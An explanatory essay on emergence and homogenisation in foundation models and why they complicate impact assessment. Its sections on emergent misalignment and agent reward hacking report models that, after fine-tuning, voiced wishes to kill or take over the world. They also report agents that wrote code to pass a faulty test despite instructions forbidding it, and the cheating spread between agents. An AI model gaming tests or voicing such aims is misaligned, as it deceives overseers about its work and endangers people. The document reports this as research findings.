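# Emergence and Homogenisation in Foundation Models, and Why They Complicate Impact Assessment

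## What foundation models, emergence, homogenisation and impact assessment are

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many organisations then use for many different tasks. The same language model can power a search engine, a coding assistant and a tool for screening job applications. The term comes from Stanford University, where over a hundred people wrote the survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), which summed up the models' significance in two words, emergence and homogenisation. Roughly, emergence means that nobody specified the model's behaviour in advance, and homogenisation means that many products depend on the same few models. Both complicate impact assessment, the practice of working out how a project or technology will affect people before deciding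 whether to go ahead, because an assessor usually starts from one known system with one known use.

### Pretraining, adaptation and scale

Today's foundation models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers repeatedly feed it examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters so that the error shrinks. For a long time, people usually had to label the examples, for instance by marking each photograph as a cat or a dog. The cost of labelling limited how much data anyone could use.

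Self-supervised learning gets round this by creating the training task from the data itself. Google's developers trained BERT, an early language model, by hiding words in ordinary sentences and having the network fill them in. OpenAI's GPT models learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Both methods work on any text, and nobody has to label it. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen; a lower loss is better.

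Learning to predict text is mainly preparation for other tasks, so this first stage of training is called pretraining. A network that predicts text well has learned a good deal about grammar, facts and style, and much of that carries over to other tasks. Fitting the model to one of these tasks is called adaptation. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples of the task. They can also prompt it without changing its parameters, by describing the task in plain words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and having the model continue the text.

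A finished product also needs software around the model. Bommasani and colleagues mention rules that restrict the output, classifiers that catch toxic text, and checks of the model's answers against relevant documents. They accept that a model that can produce toxic text might be tolerable if the people building on it take the right precautions. So assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a product built on it will be harmful or safe.

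The line between the two stages has blurred since 2021. Providers now do a lot of further training themselves before releasing a model. Capabilities increasingly improve through this "post-training", according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

None of the basic ideas was new in 2021, but the scale had changed. The Stanford group traced this to better hardware (the speed and memory of graphics processors had grown tenfold in four years), far more training data, and the Transformer, a 2017 network design that makes good use of processors working in parallel. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

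In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang recount weeks of debate and a formal tournament to choose the name, with candidates including "platform model", "pluripotent model" and "base model". "Foundation" won because a foundation comes first and is useless until someone builds on it, and because a bad one brings down whatever is built on it. The term does not imply that a model is good. It also covers more than language models, since developers have trained foundation models on images, computer code, speech and proteins. "Base model" is still a useful term for the particular foundation model underlying a given product.

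The people who train a foundation model often don't know the people who use it. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, divides AI developers into providers, who make the foundation models, and adapters, who fit them to tasks. A third role is the deployer, the organisation that uses the adapted model in a product or a decision. One firm may play all three roles. The Stanford survey divides the process further, into five steps: creating data, curating it into datasets, training the model, adapting it and deploying it. A different organisation can handle each step.

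### The 2021 definitions and the history behind them

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They use emergence to mean that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and homogenisation to mean "the consolidation of methodologies for building machine learning systems" across many applications. They write that emergence excites scientists but also makes people anxious about unforeseen consequences. Homogenisation, in their view, allows one improvement to a shared model to benefit everything built on it, but also creates single points of failure, which are components whose failure brings down whatever depends on them.

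They explain both words through a history of AI in three stages, and the history is the clearest way into what they meant.

Schneider begins with expert systems such as Dendral in the 1960s, for which people had to specify in detail how to turn an input into an output. These systems were expensive and brittle. With machine learning, which took hold in AI in the 1990s, an algorithm learns the rule from past examples, so *how* to do the task emerges from the data. The same algorithm can also be used for different tasks. Logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a few measurements into a probability, works as well on loan records as on medical ones. For images and text, though, experts still had to write code to extract useful features from the raw input.

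Deep learning removed much of that work from about 2010. Developers gave many-layered neural networks raw pixels, and the features emerged in training too. One architecture, such as the convolutional network used for images, could serve many applications, although developers still commonly trained a separate model for each kind of task.

The third stage dates from the end of 2018. Pretraining language models had been one specialism within language research, but after BERT most of the field's work was based on it. By 2021 almost all the leading language systems were adaptations of a few models. Developers now shared the model itself, including its parameters and any flaws in them. New abilities also emerged. The survey's main example is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to take on a task from a prompt alone. OpenAI had neither specifically trained GPT-3 to do this nor expected it.

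Systems share more at each of these stages, so two products built on one base model also share its architecture and learning algorithm. Meanwhile, people specify less and less of each system by hand. An assessor could, with patience, learn what an expert system would do by reading its rules, but a foundation model has no such rules to read. Bommasani and colleagues considered the two trends together and concluded that, as long as emergence leaves a model's abilities and flaws uncertain, "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business".

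### What people mean by emergence

The 2021 definition of emergence is so wide that, by the survey's own history, it covers even logistic regression, because an algorithm induces the rule from examples. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, liked the survey but thought this definition better described a self-organising system, which tends to *produce* emergent behaviour. Steinhardt reserves "emergence" for a qualitative change that comes from varying a quantity, as when ice melts because the temperature rises. The change is often abrupt but need not be.

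That idea goes back to *More Is Different*, in which the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same simple laws but denied that anyone could therefore work out the world from them. He argued that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity. His main example was superconductivity, which physicists could not explain until thirty years after they had all the fundamental laws they needed. Similarly, developers of neural networks can print out every parameter of a model and still not know what it will do.

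*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) narrows Steinhardt's definition to make it testable. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then did clearly better than chance. Other researchers dispute how sharp such jumps are.

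"Larger" is also ambiguous. It can refer to parameters, training data or the computation spent on training, and a model can be larger by one measure but not another. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model Gopher but took about as much computation to train. Wei and colleagues accept that better data may lower the size at which an ability appears. Whether an ability is emergent therefore depends on the family of models and the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explicitly defines emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a chosen measurement. On this view, calling something emergent gives researchers a hypothesis to analyse rather than an explanation.

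Complexity scientists define emergence more strictly. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say that a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description of it still predicts what it will do. Their standard case is fluid dynamics, where engineers can forecast a flow from its bulk properties without tracking every molecule. This definition doesn't require a jump in test scores, and a jump wouldn't be enough, because the evidence has to come from inside the network. One of their better candidates is OthelloGPT, a network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and that turned out to contain an internal representation of the board. This representation did not result from scaling up. They stop short of calling this emergence, partly because the evidence that the network uses the representation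 to choose its moves is weak.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate "knowledge-out" emergence, where simple parts following simple rules produce rich structure, as in a crystal, from "knowledge-in" emergence, where a system takes in structure from a complicated environment. Language models belong to the second kind, along with brains and economies. But Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into a network. This is close to the reverse of the 2021 sense, in which behaviour is emergent because it comes from training rather than from an engineer's design. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) is closer to the complexity scientists' usage, and reserves the word for order that grows out of many simple components interacting locally, without outside coordination. People who disagree about whether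 language models "really" show emergence are often using different definitions.

Saying that nobody built an ability into a model is a much weaker claim than saying that the ability goes beyond anything in the training data, though the two are easily confused. A model that nobody designed to translate French may have thousands of translations in its training data. In a 2023 talk, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, the language model researcher Anna Rogers argued that nobody had shown that any model's abilities went beyond its training data, or even had a method for showing it. The 2021 sense of emergence does not depend on whether she was right.

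The wide sense of emergence matters most for impact assessment. Suppose a small model picks up an ethnic stereotype from its training text. Nobody specified this behaviour, so an assessor will not find it in a specification. It is emergent in the wide sense, although the model has crossed no size threshold and a complexity scientist would see nothing emergent in it. The 2022 sense adds a separate worry, that tests on this year's model may be a poor guide to next year's.

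### What people mean by homogenisation

Taken literally, the 2021 definition of homogenisation is about methods. When Bommasani and Liang restated the idea soon afterwards, they described the same few *models* being used repeatedly as the basis for many applications. These are different claims, since two banks that each train a Transformer on their own records use the same method but have different models.

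Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, study the sharing of methods, which they call "unification". They identify two waves of it. Deep learning largely displaced older techniques around 2015, and then Transformers, first used in machine translation, spread to vision, speech recognition and protein folding. They distinguish unification from foundation models. AlphaFold is a Transformer trained only to predict protein structure, and a foundation model could in principle use another design. Most of the risks they see in unification develop slowly, such as the risk that a field can no longer easily change direction because everyone has learned the same technique.

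Sharing base models leads more directly to a single point of failure. Schneider notes that it also comes with reliance on a few datasets and on the few organisations that can afford the training. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) links homogenisation to "conventional choices", which developers make out of convenience, or for lack of an alternative, without knowing their effect.

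A related term, algorithmic monoculture, comes from work on decisions about people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses it for cases where "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". The analogy is with farming, where one pathogen can destroy a region that grows a single crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens the term to include systems that only share components, such as training data or a base model. The wider definition suits foundation models better, because two companies that adapt the same base model seldom end up with identical systems.

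The same paper introduces outcome homogenisation, in which particular people get the bad outcome from *every* decision-maker they meet. If every employer's screening software rejects the same job applicant, that person can't get a job by applying elsewhere. Shared models do not necessarily lead to shared outcomes. In the experiments in *Picking on the Same Person*, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how the researchers had adapted it. Human recruiters with the same prejudices can also all reject the same person, with no algorithm involved. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such systematic exclusion at all. Raghavan was one of the two people who defined the term in 2021.

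Some writers use "homogenisation" even more loosely. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, applies it to any convergence of outputs, processes or architectures. Others use it to mean that people's work becomes more alike when they write or program with AI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) cautions that programmers who use AI may settle on the same conventions while their underlying strategies stay varied. Similarity at one level is weak evidence of similarity at another, including between methods, base models and outcomes.

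### What an impact assessment asks

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) defines impact assessment as identifying "the future consequences of a current or proposed action", and an impact as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. IAIA's *General information* page adds that the assessment should come before the decision, and lists environmental, social, health and economic effects among its subjects. For an AI system, assessors need to establish what the system is, what it is for, whom it affects, how likely and how bad the effects are, and who is accountable for them. A hospital that plans to buy software for sorting X-rays can make a fair attempt at all five questions. The provider of a base model already has trouble with the second, because other people have yet to invent the uses. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in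 2021 that it is easier to reason about specific systems deployed to specific users than about a model that could become part of any number of unforeseen systems.

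## How models acquire behaviour that nobody specified

People who call a model's behaviour emergent may mean that nobody specified it, that nobody anticipated it, or that nobody understands it even after seeing it. Only the first is the 2021 definition. The differences matter to an assessor, who can test for behaviour that nobody specified if someone thinks of it beforehand. Behaviour that nobody anticipated may also have a good explanation a year later.

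### Why predicting words teaches other tasks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the average of this loss, which has no separate term for tasks such as translation or arithmetic.

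A language model can learn tasks that nobody specified because its training text contains examples of them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2 and the 40 gigabytes of web pages used to train it. On one page, someone complains about the word "perfume" and adds that it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". If "parfum" is one token and a model gives it a probability of 1 in 100 after the colon, the loss is about 4.6, but if the model has learned enough French to give it 1 in 2, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours changes that make the model better at translating, although its developers asked only for better prediction. A textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), adds that a model may learn tasks this way that nobody yet knows about.

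Radford and colleagues also put the argument formally. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system must estimate p(output | input, task), and the task can be written into the input as text, as in "translate to French" followed by an English sentence and its French version. Predicting the French part of that sequence is the same as translating. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore also do every task demonstrated in the text as well as possible. Real training stops far short of that, and in 2019 Radford and colleagues described the idea that a large enough model would begin to learn tasks this way only as "speculation".

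GPT-2 gave the idea weak support. It scored 11.5 on a French-to-English test using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than substituting words one at a time. Radford and colleagues were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data, though about 10 megabytes of French remained.

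### What GPT-3 could do that GPT-2 could not

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3's in-context learning, its ability to learn a task from the prompt. They typically gave it 10 to 100 worked examples and then a new case to complete. What the model learns from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt.

Radford and colleagues had prompted GPT-2 with examples too, but it made little use of them. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions test, and GPT-3 answered 29.9%. GPT-3 scored 39.2 on the French-to-English test. Size may not explain all the improvement in translation, because OpenAI had stopped filtering out other languages and 7% of GPT-3's training text was not English. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes GPT-2 as mostly lacking the ability to do untrained tasks from few or no examples.

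An artificial puzzle shows most clearly that examples in the prompt help. Brown and colleagues inserted stray punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word and had GPT-3 recover the original. It recovered 8% of words from a description of the task alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. GPT-3 also got 80% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got fewer than 10%. Memorisation can't explain much of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the sum. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training.

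Nobody specified in-context learning, but it is less clear whether anyone anticipated it. Bommasani and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote in their 2021 survey that nobody had. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, had already predicted that performance on such tasks would rise with more computation and data. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale, and they trained GPT-3 to test this. But their hypothesis concerned the general trend, and did not let them predict that the largest model would manage three-digit sums but still be unable to spell a word backwards.

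### The induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, traced part of the mechanism behind in-context learning to a small circuit of two attention heads. An attention head is a component of a Transformer that, at each position in a text, picks out certain earlier positions and copies information from them. The second head in the circuit, called the induction head, depends on the first, which sits in an earlier layer of the network.

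Suppose the model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next token. The first head attaches to every token a note of the token before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |
| Note: comes after | – | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The |

The model is now at position 9, where the token is "cat". The induction head searches the notes for "cat" and finds it in the note at position 3. It copies the token at that position, "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Once "sat" is at position 10, the same search leads to "on" at position 4, and the model can repeat the whole sentence this way.

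The rule works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running the model on random sequences of tokens, repeated once, where no memorised phrase could help. Nobody wrote the rule into the network, but people repeat names and phrases when they write, so copying earlier patterns lowers the loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that earlier research had linked in-context learning to the way words in natural language come in bursts, and finds that longer contexts delay the circuit's formation.

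The circuit forms abruptly. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, because a model that uses its context should find later tokens easier. At first the difference was under 0.15. Somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for a large model is the first 1–2%, it rose to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability late in the text that it gives early on. Induction heads appeared in the same window. Models with a single layer acquired neither the heads nor much in-context learning. (This jump occurs while one model trains, so it is separate from the disputed jumps between small models and large ones.)

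The circuit also causes mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better during this window at completing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared several times. But they became worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. Models may learn at this point to combine their layers, which would make many circuits possible at once. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token as well as the current one, which normally takes two heads. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small models took away much of the ability. *A circuit for predicting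 hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same removal experiment on somewhat larger models and artificial sequences. Without induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for the largest models, and copying "sat" is much simpler than adding three-digit numbers. They suggest that the same heads also match similar patterns, not just identical ones, and that this might account for most in-context learning. But after the jump, their measure of in-context learning was about the same for models of very different sizes, whereas the scores that Brown and colleagues report rose steeply with size. Induction heads probably explain how models come to use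 their context at all, but they don't explain why GPT-3 was so much better at it than GPT-2.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, speaks of "creation without understanding" because each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, yet nobody can in practice work out from the neurons what a whole network will be able to do. The phrase, which Havlík admits is an exaggeration, doesn't distinguish between predicting an ability and explaining it. Induction heads show that researchers can sometimes explain an ability they didn't predict. Using circuits as an early warning is harder than using them to explain an ability afterwards.

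### Emergent misalignment in further training

Adaptation can produce unforeseen behaviour too. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, which is a fairer figure than the 20% on eight questions they had picked afterwards for interesting answers.

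In one control, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the misalignment. In another, the training examples presented insecure code as teaching material. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on these examples still wrote insecure code at a similar rate but did not become broadly misaligned. The misalignment seems to depend on whether the training answers look like the work of someone who means harm.

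The teaching control is less reassuring than it first looked. In one set of experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), 35.8% of answers were misaligned after ordinary insecure-code training, compared with 0.6% after the teaching version. That second rate rose to 7.3% when the prompt recalled the teaching context, so a standard test would have missed most of the problem. The effect appeared when a different model had written the training answers, but almost vanished when the same model had written them.

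Fine-tuning on bad advice can have the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets produced broad misalignment, while sets of correct advice did not. One model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, also produced broad misalignment when the score rewarded bad advice.

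Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of twelve openly available models, only two showed it in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four of the models it tested, which is consistent with this pattern because the two with published sizes also have more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared after the model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

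The misalignment that follows insecure-code training is the best example here of behaviour that nobody anticipated or specified, since the training examples contained code and no threats. Researchers now partly understand it. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and found one that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the misaligned models. After insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment. These findings don't explain why most of the smaller models are unaffected.

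### Cheating among agents

A model's behaviour can also change without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 AI agents, each a working session of a model that can read files, write code and run tests. The agents ran on six models, five of them OpenAI's, and most used gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

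When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was left out. Once the record contained submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

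An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a second problem, for which every agent started with an empty record. On that problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had been shown an accepted cheat during the first problem and 32% among those that had not. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

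Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first exposure, the overall cheating rate had risen from 11% to 30%, but to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. No agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

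Nobody specified this behaviour, and the instructions ruled it out. Vaid had, however, predicted from research on human conformity that approval would spread cheating. Changing only the label on a cheat from "rejected" to "accepted" made copying far more common, so agents seem to treat acceptance as permission. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

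The experiments all used one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so we can't infer from them how often such episodes start in real use. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model among the six, never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An assessor who tested gpt-5.6-luna only as a single agent working alone would have found the 7% figure and had no sign of the 94%.

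## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

An assessor who finds that a model can't do something dangerous will want to know whether the next, larger version could. If abilities improve gradually with size, the scores of smaller models give some warning. If abilities appear suddenly, every smaller model may score zero, giving no warning before a model with the ability has been trained. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which pattern is closer to the truth.

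### The 2022 thresholds

Wei and colleagues gathered published results in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose well above it. They measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Many of the results came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two members of the team sorted 210 of its tasks by hand, and classed 67 as emergent in this sense. These are some of the thresholds they list, from BIG-Bench and elsewhere:

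| Test | Model family | Training operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context (telling word senses apart) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

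These models are all long out of date, and even among them the threshold for a given task varied from model to model. On a BIG-Bench test that mixes addition, subtraction and multiplication, GPT-3 models began to score well above zero at about 2 × 10²² training operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. A version of PaLM, a later Google model, with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not.

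Word in Context shows how a flat score can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one at a similar size. PaLM kept the same basic design, used about eight times the computation, and did better than guessing.

Ways of using a model can have thresholds too. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning before answering did better than ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Someone who had tried this only on smaller models would reasonably have given up on it.

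### Jumps that come from the scoring

Wei and colleagues also noted that a test which accepts only a perfect answer could hide steady improvement. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers, which fell with scale even among models that scored no better than chance. They considered the scoring method at best a partial explanation for the jumps, because several remained when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

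In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made much more of it. Suppose that a correct answer is 10 tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰:

| Probability that each token is right | Average number right out of 10 | Probability that all 10 are right |
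|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The first two columns improve steadily. In the last column, a model that gets 8 tokens in 10 right still looks close to useless, and most of the improvement comes at the end. The definition of the loss implies the same pattern. An answer of k tokens is right with probability e^(−k × loss), so when k is large, a smooth fall in loss produces a steep rise in accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real errors are not independent, but the curves from this simple model look much like the published ones.

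Multiple-choice marking can have a similar effect. On a question with two options, a model's mark jumps from zero to full when the probability it puts on the right answer rises from 49% to 51%. Small tests add to the problem, because a model with a 0.6% chance of getting each question right will more often than not score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, the share of exactly correct answers rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better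 than chance on exact answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. In one set of small networks that compressed and rebuilt photographs, the error shrank steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a particular size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters likewise improved steadily on single characters but seemed to jump when they had to get several right in a row.

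Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice marking. How much this proves depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those metrics overall. Schaeffer and colleagues found better evidence when they replaced multiple-choice marking with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and several of LaMDA's jumps vanished. They claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages, and said that language models might still have emergent ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still presents the dispute as Wei against Schaeffer, but later experiments have found problems with both positions.

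### Thresholds of pretraining loss

A smoother metric is not always a better measure of an ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four-option questions. One model always puts all its probability on option A, and another always gives each option 25%. Neither does better than chance, but the first has a Brier score of 1.5 and the second has 0.75, where lower is better. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less overconfident, without getting any better at identifying the right answer.

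Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model in Schaeffer's comparison beat this kind of uninformed guessing. If so, the ability did appear late, but they had to guess how Schaeffer had scaled the scores. The loss results from 2022 have a similar weakness. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones, and the two losses diverged only around the scale at which accuracy rose. Havlík argues that what a score means relative to a sensible baseline for the task matters too, not only whether the metric is continuous.

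Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same pretraining loss got nearly the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. For the exam questions, the turning point remained when they scored answers by the probability of the correct option, or by the Brier score measured against 0.75.

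A small model trained on enough data can reach the same pretraining loss as a larger model trained on less, and it then seems to have the same abilities. This helps explain why the model size at which an ability appears varied so much. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss but present in models with lower loss.

Scores rose gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below the threshold of 2.2. This makes the ability easier to forecast after scores begin to rise, but no easier before then, because the earlier scores don't indicate what will follow. The threshold also depends on the training text and how it was divided into tokens, so an assessor can't apply it to another company's model.

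### Training the same model hundreds of times

Nearly all of this evidence compares one model at each size. But the result of training depends partly on chance, because a random seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their seed.

In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards, with hints about each digit's position. The researchers trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters: those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly failed. As model size increased, more of the models fell into the successful cluster.

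If someone trained only one model at each size, an ability could seem to appear suddenly because one model happened to come from the low cluster and the next from the high one. Progress would look smooth if both came from the same cluster. Suppose 40% of models succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The typical result changes from failure to success, although the probability of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. In the addition experiments, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually, even where the most common score rose sharply.

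Zhao and colleagues found one real discontinuity when they varied the number of layers. Highly successful models first appeared quite abruptly at three layers, well below the number at which most models succeeded. A single failed run at that size would have wrongly suggested that the model was too small for the task.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. The two clusters still appeared, so they were not a product of exact-match scoring.

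Training a full-sized language model this many times would cost too much, so they instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. In the main experiments, they did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. The larger model reached that level consistently with the 10% mixture.

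Zhao and colleagues still found the split at 10% when they measured the loss on the MMLU answers, but the copies' loss on their training data formed a single smooth peak. This suggests that models with similar pretraining loss can differ on a particular task, contrary to the idea that pretraining loss determines what a model can do.

The Qwen experiment is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. The copies kept most of the original model's training, so the experiment shows how they relearned something rather than how a language model first acquires it. Random guessing on MMLU gets 25%, so a copy that scored zero was failing to give valid answers. The clusters differed mainly in whether a copy had picked up the multiple-choice format.

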